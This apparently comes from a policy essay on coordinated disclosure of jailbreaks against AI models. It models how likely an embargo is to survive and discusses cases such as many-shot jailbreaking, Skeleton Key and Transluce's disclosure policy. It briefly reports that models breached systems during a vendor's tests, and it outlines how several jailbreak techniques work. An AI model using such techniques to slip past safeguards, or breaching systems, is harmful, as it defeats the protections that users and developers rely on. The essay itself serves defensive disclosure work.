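Pliny's reason is also not an argument for reporting privately, because the report that led to the Fable 5 order was private. Since then, Anthropic has promised to tell the government quickly about significant jailbreaks and to take part in a federal clearinghouse for software flaws. A universal jailbreak would almost certainly count as significant. A jailbreaker who wanted above all to avoid another ban might therefore tell nobody, including the developer. This may be the order's worst effect on disclosure, because it gives people a reason to hide the jailbreaks that developers most need to hear about.

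Withholding jailbreaks may not prevent restrictions either. According to an announcement that Willison quotes, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 on 26 June to a small group of trusted partners at the government's request. The public had not yet had a chance to jailbreak the model.

The fear of bans is also a fragile reason for restraint. Someone who withholds a jailbreak only because they fear losing access to models no longer has a reason to do so once the government becomes more predictable, or when the model is open-weight and nobody can recall it. Concern that a prompt might help someone attack a hospital would still apply in both cases. Pliny may have had both concerns, but the Fable 5 order can explain only the one about bans.

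One announcement is weak evidence of a new norm. Pliny had reported some jailbreaks privately before, so withholding this one was less of a change than it seemed. Other people also kept sharing jailbreaks. In November 2026, The Hacker News' *Researchers Uncover Prompt Adware Hidden in OpenAI Codex Jailbreak Toolkit* (2026) described a toolkit for jailbreaking OpenAI's coding agent that also made the agent insert advertisements into its answers for a third-party service that gives access to AI models. The toolkit's maker needed as many users as possible and had little reason to consider Pliny's opinion.

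Pliny's example could still influence people on BASI and other servers where Pliny is admired. The experienced jailbreakers who find the most serious techniques also have the most to lose from a ban, since they spend so much time with the newest models. If several of them withheld universal jailbreaks but kept posting mild ones, that would be a real change, affecting the posts most likely to do harm. So far only one case is publicly known, and it looks more like an exception than a trend.

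## Whether an embargo can hold when others may post

Pliny could withhold the July technique but couldn't stop anyone else from finding and posting it. Every private report has this weakness, because an embargo binds only the people who agreed to it. Whether coordinated disclosure can work alongside public posting therefore depends on how likely a technique is to stay secret until developers have a fix.

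### How an embargo fails

An embargo fails most obviously through rediscovery, when someone outside the agreement finds the same jailbreak and posts it. That person has broken no promise and may not know that an embargo exists.

Leaks become more likely when the reporter tells several developers, because each has engineers, managers and perhaps contractors who need to know about the flaw, and any of these people may talk. A developer may also publish early on purpose, because it has finished its own fix or wants to be the first to announce the flaw.

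A fix can also reveal the flaw. In ordinary software, attackers compare a patched program with the old version to see what changed. Outsiders can't inspect a classifier on a developer's server, but they can notice that a model has started refusing something it used to answer. If the fix blocks only some wordings, they may work out what the developer is trying to stop and look for a wording that still works. They may also try the blocked prompt on another company's model.

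### A simple model

The first two risks fit into a short formula:

survival probability = (1 − p)^n × (1 − q)^k

Here n is the number of outsiders looking for jailbreaks, and p is the chance that each of them finds this jailbreak and posts it before the embargo ends. The reporter has told k developers, and each leaks with probability q. The first factor is the chance that no outsider posts the jailbreak, and the second is the chance that no developer leaks it.

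Suppose p is 0.5%, q is 2% and the reporter tells six developers. With 500 outsiders, the embargo has about a 7% chance of surviving:

0.995^500 × 0.98^6 ≈ 0.08 × 0.89 ≈ 0.07

With 20 outsiders, the chance is about 80%. These inputs and those in the table are invented. The table also gives the results for telling only one developer.

| Outsiders looking | One developer told | Six developers told |
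|---|---|---|
| 20 | 89% | 80% |
| 100 | 59% | 54% |
| 500 | 8% | 7% |

Telling five more developers about a jailbreak noticeably raises the risk of a leak if few people could find it themselves, but makes almost no difference if hundreds could, because it will probably become public anyway. A reporter with an easily found jailbreak therefore has little reason not to tell the other affected developers.

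If a fix has probability r of revealing the flaw, multiplying the result by (1 − r) accounts for that risk. An r of 10% would lower the 80% to 72%.

The formula assumes that outsiders succeed or fail independently of one another, which is unrealistic because some jailbreaks use a trick that many people are already trying, while others need an idea that nobody else is likely to have. For the same average p, this variation makes embargoes more likely to survive than the formula predicts. Suppose outsiders can't find half of all jailbreaks, and each outsider has a 1% chance of finding and posting any given jailbreak in the other half. The average is still 0.5%, but with 500 outsiders and six developers, the average chance of survival rises from 7% to about 45%. Nearly all the surviving embargoes cover jailbreaks that outsiders can't find.

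Communication between jailbreakers can have the opposite effect by raising p. If one person posts a hint, everyone who reads it becomes more likely to find the jailbreak. An estimate of p based on people working alone would then be too low, and the embargo would be less likely to hold than estimated.

### How often people rediscover software flaws

*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) measured how often a second party independently reported the same software flaw. It covered 2,679 flaws, mostly serious ones, in the browsers Chrome and Firefox, the phone system Android and the encryption library OpenSSL. The overall rediscovery rate was 12.7%, with 10.8% for Chrome, 14.0% for Firefox and 21.9% for Android. The 3.5% rate for OpenSSL means little because it comes from two duplicates among 57 flaws, and the project's records are incomplete. For example, two teams found the Heartbleed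 flaw within days of each other, but OpenSSL credited only one.

In both Chrome and Android, more than 60% of rediscoveries came within a month of the first report, and only 10 of Chrome's 195 rediscovered flaws took longer than six months. Part of this pattern comes from how the researchers counted, since people have little reason to report a flaw once a patch is out. Even so, it suggests that shortening an embargo from 90 days to 30 may remove less of the risk than one would expect.

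RAND, an American research institute, got a lower figure from a different kind of data. Its sample was 207 exploits that a private research group developed between 2002 and 2016, according to Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate*. CyberScoop reports that other people had found about 5.7% of the flaws in a given stockpile after a year, and about 40% after 14 years. Ablon's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* defines this "collision rate" as the percentage that others independently discover and disclose in a given period. It therefore leaves out people who found a flaw and kept quiet, such as criminals. They don't break an embargo, but they may be using the flaw to attack people during it.

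The two studies probably differ because they looked at different flaws. Many people search Chrome and Android for bugs, often for a bounty. RAND's group worked in private, and its members traded in a market where a flaw loses value once others know about it, so they had reason to prefer flaws others would miss.

Most embargoes would hold if outsiders rediscovered jailbreaks as often as they rediscover software vulnerabilities, even if everyone who found one posted it. At the rediscovery rate Herr and colleagues found for software, an embargo shared with six developers would survive about 77% of the time (0.873 × 0.89). At RAND's one-year rate, it would survive about 84% of the time.

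No one appears to have published a rediscovery rate for jailbreaks, and the software rates may be a poor substitute. Ordinary jailbreaks are probably rediscovered more often than software flaws, because thousands of hobbyists can type prompts into a chatbot, while finding a serious flaw in Chrome takes specialist skill. A universal jailbreak for a well-defended model may be rediscovered less often, since outside testers found none for Anthropic's newest classifiers.

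Developers could measure how often different people find the same jailbreak by counting duplicate reports to their bounty programmes, as Herr and colleagues did for software vulnerabilities. They would first have to decide when two prompts are the same jailbreak, and one workable rule is that a single fix blocks both. They would also have to exclude rewordings from the same person. The first version of Herr and colleagues' study had a similar problem because it counted some repeat reports and automatically generated duplicates. Correcting the data lowered the Chrome and Firefox rates by about three percentage points each.

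### What advance warnings achieved

Developers have sometimes warned one another before publishing a jailbreak. Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024) describes a technique that fills a prompt with a long series of examples in which an AI answers forbidden questions. The technique became possible because the maximum input length grew from about that of a long essay at the start of 2023 to about that of several novels a year later. It worked on models from Anthropic and other companies. Anthropic confidentially briefed competitors and academics, then published the method in April 2024.

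Anthropic said it published the attack to get more researchers working on a fix and to encourage developers to share such findings. It also thought the attack was simple enough for someone else to find soon, if nobody had already, and that the models of the time did not yet pose catastrophic risks. The last two reasons support a short embargo in this case but a longer one for a jailbreak that is harder to find and works on a more dangerous model.

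The delay gave Anthropic time to add some defences to its own systems. Training the model to refuse such prompts only increased the number of examples an attacker needed. Checking and modifying the prompt before the model processed it worked better, and in one case reduced the attack's success rate from 61% to 2%. Anthropic did not report how much notice it gave the other developers or whether any of them had a fix ready, so the benefit to their users is unknown.

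Microsoft did something similar that year with a technique it called Skeleton Key, which gets a model to attach a warning to a forbidden answer instead of refusing. In tests in April and May 2024, the technique worked on seven models from Meta, Google, OpenAI, Mistral, Anthropic and Cohere. Microsoft told the affected companies before publishing, updated its own Copilot assistants, and added detection to a filter it offers customers who run other companies' models on its servers.

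Microsoft's filter could therefore protect some users whether or not the model's developer had acted. Microsoft also reported in its warning that GPT-4 resisted the technique unless the attacker put the request in the system message, which most products don't let users edit. This suggested to other developers that training a model to treat system messages and user messages differently would help. But Microsoft, like Anthropic, did not report what the other companies changed during the notice period.

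Neither company reported a leak, which is some evidence that professional researchers at competing firms can keep a secret for a while. These cases are weak evidence that hobbyists' embargoes would last, because a company chooses when to start its own embargo and has staff who already know whom to call. Companies are also more likely to publicise a warning that went smoothly.

Jailbreaks that work on many companies' models kept appearing. Microsoft's *Jailbreaking is (mostly) simpler than you think* (2025) describes another simple method that worked on most leading systems. The following month, the CERT Coordination Center published its note on Inception and a second shared jailbreak. If Inception still worked on Claude in November 2026, as Kuszmar says in the iGuRu.gr report, seven weeks' notice did not lead to a lasting fix.

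A 2026 case illustrates how hard it is to get several developers to publish together, although it did not involve a jailbreak. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company Irregular told Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta in late July that their models had breached systems during its tests. Irregular considered this a single issue, but the four companies disclosed it separately, and Google went last. If the issue had been a jailbreak that worked on all four companies' models, the first announcement could have led attackers to try it on the other three.

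### The view that coordination is futile

Some people think embargoes on jailbreaks are pointless because so many others are looking for the same tricks. The 7% result supports this view, as does FAR.AI's finding that anyone could locate the building blocks of some working jailbreaks in about fifteen minutes. Anthropic expected others to discover many-shot jailbreaking.

But an embargo can do some good even if it fails before its end date. If a 90-day embargo had only a 7% chance of lasting to the end, and posts and leaks were equally likely every day, the jailbreak would stay secret for about 32 days on average. It would have a 59% chance of staying secret for the first 18 days, the time Anthropic took to announce its new Fable 5 classifier after the government intervened. Both figures would be lower if rediscovery came early, as it did in Chrome and Android.

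A short embargo on an easy jailbreak makes more sense than none if the developer can fix the flaw quickly. A developer that takes six months gets little benefit from secrecy, and the reporter has little reason to wait.

The futility argument also leaves out what the jailbreak unlocks. If a prompt only makes a model write rude poems, it matters little whether there is an embargo or whether it holds. The hardest case is a prompt that is easy to find and gives real help with a cyberattack, because it probably won't stay secret and its disclosure could do serious harm. In that case, the developer could tighten its classifiers immediately, accept more false alarms for a few days, and loosen them when it has a more precise fix.

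### Reserving embargoes for hard-to-find jailbreaks

Others would limit coordination to jailbreaks that are hard to find and substantially help attackers. This corresponds to the model's case with 20 outsiders. Anthropic's experience with government testers supports the assumption that few people can find these jailbreaks. Anthropic says public bounties bring in many varied reports, while specialist teams find subtle attacks that require deep technical knowledge.

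Transluce, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, adopted a version of this approach in August 2026. Under its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, Transluce generally tells developers about universal jailbreaks, and about weaknesses in safeguards against serious cyber and biological misuse, before it tells the public, and it normally waits no more than 60 days to publish. For most other flaws in model behaviour, such as flattery or hate speech, it decides case by case whether to give developers notice. It considers, among other things, whether publicity would help consumers choose safer products without giving much help to attackers.

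The policy also gives developers a reason to treat testers well. Transluce may withhold advance notice from a company that lacks a reasonable disclosure policy with a safe harbour or has repeatedly retaliated against researchers. A well-known evaluator can make that threat credibly, but a single hobbyist probably can't.

Transluce counts a weakness as a security vulnerability only if a specific, feasible technical fix exists, and gives universal jailbreaks as an example. Developers can often block a known universal jailbreak, but they may not know whether they can do so without making the model much less useful until someone reports it privately. The definition can therefore be hard to apply before then.

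A hobbyist also can't easily tell whether a jailbreak is hard to find. The time it took and whether the pieces came from public forums are rough guides, but a lucky guess in the first hour may be one that nobody else would make. A sensible default is to report anything that unlocks serious cyber or biological help to the developer, who can compare it with other reports.

Automation could also make hard jailbreaks easy to find. FAR.AI's toolkit and the American and British testing institutes' system have already produced universal jailbreaks automatically. As such tools become cheaper, people without unusual skill can run searches that used to need an expert, which raises both n and p in the model. Long embargoes may therefore work for fewer jailbreaks, unless safeguards improve faster than the tools for attacking them.

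### Announcing the flaw and withholding the prompt

Staged release is a compromise in which the finder reports the full jailbreak to the developer, announces publicly that it exists, and withholds the prompt until there is a fix or a deadline passes. It combines a private report with the limited disclosure that CERT/CC recognises. The finder could still warn the public and claim credit immediately, using a cryptographic hash or a trusted tester to support the claim.

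An announcement makes rediscovery more likely, though, because other people learn that there is something to find. Suppose it doubles p from 0.5% to 1%. With 20 outsiders and six developers, the survival probability falls from 80% to 72%. If the news also attracts another 80 people to the search, the probability falls to about 32%. These numbers are invented too, but they suggest that the size of the audience, which is large for Pliny's announcements, matters more than the hint itself.

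An announcement can warn users without much narrowing the search for the jailbreak if it says only that a universal jailbreak exists for the model and that the developer has it. Adding that the technique relies on role-play or encoded text narrows the search considerably. Project Zero's trial notices, which leave out all technical details, are a good model.

Staged release can't satisfy people who want to experiment with a prompt while it still works on the newest model, because they would have to wait. It also can't satisfy people who object to the safeguards altogether, who would not want to help repair them.

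The finder may also have good reason to withhold some details after the deadline. Transluce may keep some of its attack prompts private so it can later check whether a developer fixed the weakness or only blocked the published examples. A hobbyist could do the same by publishing one prompt and keeping several variants for testing.

### Models that nobody can patch

Open-weight models are difficult for all three positions, because an embargo can't end with a fix that reaches every copy. The Skeleton Key jailbreak that Microsoft published, for example, affected Meta's Llama 3, among other models. Meta could improve the next version, and companies that hosted Llama could add filters, but someone running a private copy could keep using the technique indefinitely.

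This is the best case for the view that coordination is futile. It equally weakens the argument that posting a prompt puts useful pressure on the developer, since the developer can't recall the model however much publicity the prompt gets.

An embargo on a hard-to-find, high-uplift jailbreak also protects less on an open-weight model than on a hosted one, because capable attackers can retrain the open-weight model instead. Keeping the prompt secret mainly slows down people who lack the skill or equipment to do that, though it could still give hosting companies a few weeks to prepare. Transluce's policy lets it notify both the developer and the platforms that host an affected model.

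Staged release works best here if the finder never publishes the most dangerous details. The finder can still announce the weakness and help hosting companies and the developer of the next version. Transluce makes a similar exception for information that would mainly benefit malicious actors, especially when nobody can feasibly patch the system.

A jailbreak found on an open-weight model may also work on a hosted one. A guest on CyberScoop's September 2026 podcast *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards* describes jailbreaks found on small open-weight models that transferred directly to leading systems. People can search for these jailbreaks on their own computers, where no developer can monitor their prompts or ban their accounts. Finders should therefore test a prompt on hosted models before deciding that an embargo would protect nobody.

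### Jailbreaks that work on many developers' models

A jailbreak that affects several companies is more likely to become public during an embargo, because the reporter has to tell more developers, which raises k, and people experimenting with any of the affected models might find it, which raises n. The futility argument is therefore stronger for these jailbreaks than for those that affect only one company. But early disclosure also exposes more users, so there is more to gain from even a few weeks of secrecy.

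Notifying everyone currently falls to the reporter. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found that the organisations receiving reports do not share them with others by default. Researchers had repeatedly asked the team where to send flaws affecting several developers. These reports often had to go to several places, each with its own form, and the forms had between seven and 53 fields. Only three of the 12 systems accepted anonymous reports, which would discourage many people who use a pseudonym on Discord or X.

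Longpre and colleagues built a shared form for reporting flaws. A reporter fills it in once, anonymously if they prefer, and can send it to several developers and coordinators at the same time. The form builds on earlier proposals by Longpre and by Cattell, and the team consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The form should make multi-company reports much easier, but it can't make the recipients fix the flaw or keep it secret.

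Sending a report to every company on a list would increase the risk of leaks without helping those whose models are unaffected. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) suggests routing reports by tags, so that Meta, for instance, would receive those marked "Llama 3.3". This would keep k close to the number of developers that need to act. The proposal would also let government agencies subscribe to reports about cybersecurity, which might discourage reports from jailbreakers who fear another Fable 5 order.

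Developers also work at different speeds. Waiting for the slowest company can keep the public uninformed for months, but publishing sooner leaves that company's users exposed. Software disclosure usually handles this with a fixed deadline, and staged release makes the deadline less dangerous. On that date, the finder could publish a general description and the names of the companies that had confirmed a fix, but hold back the prompt for longer. The slow developer would face publicity, but its users would not immediately be exposed to a prompt that anyone could copy.

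For an embargo to hold, the companies that fix the flaw early would have to avoid describing it in their own announcements. They would also need to agree on a publication date before they start, since a company that has already protected its own users has little to lose by publishing first.
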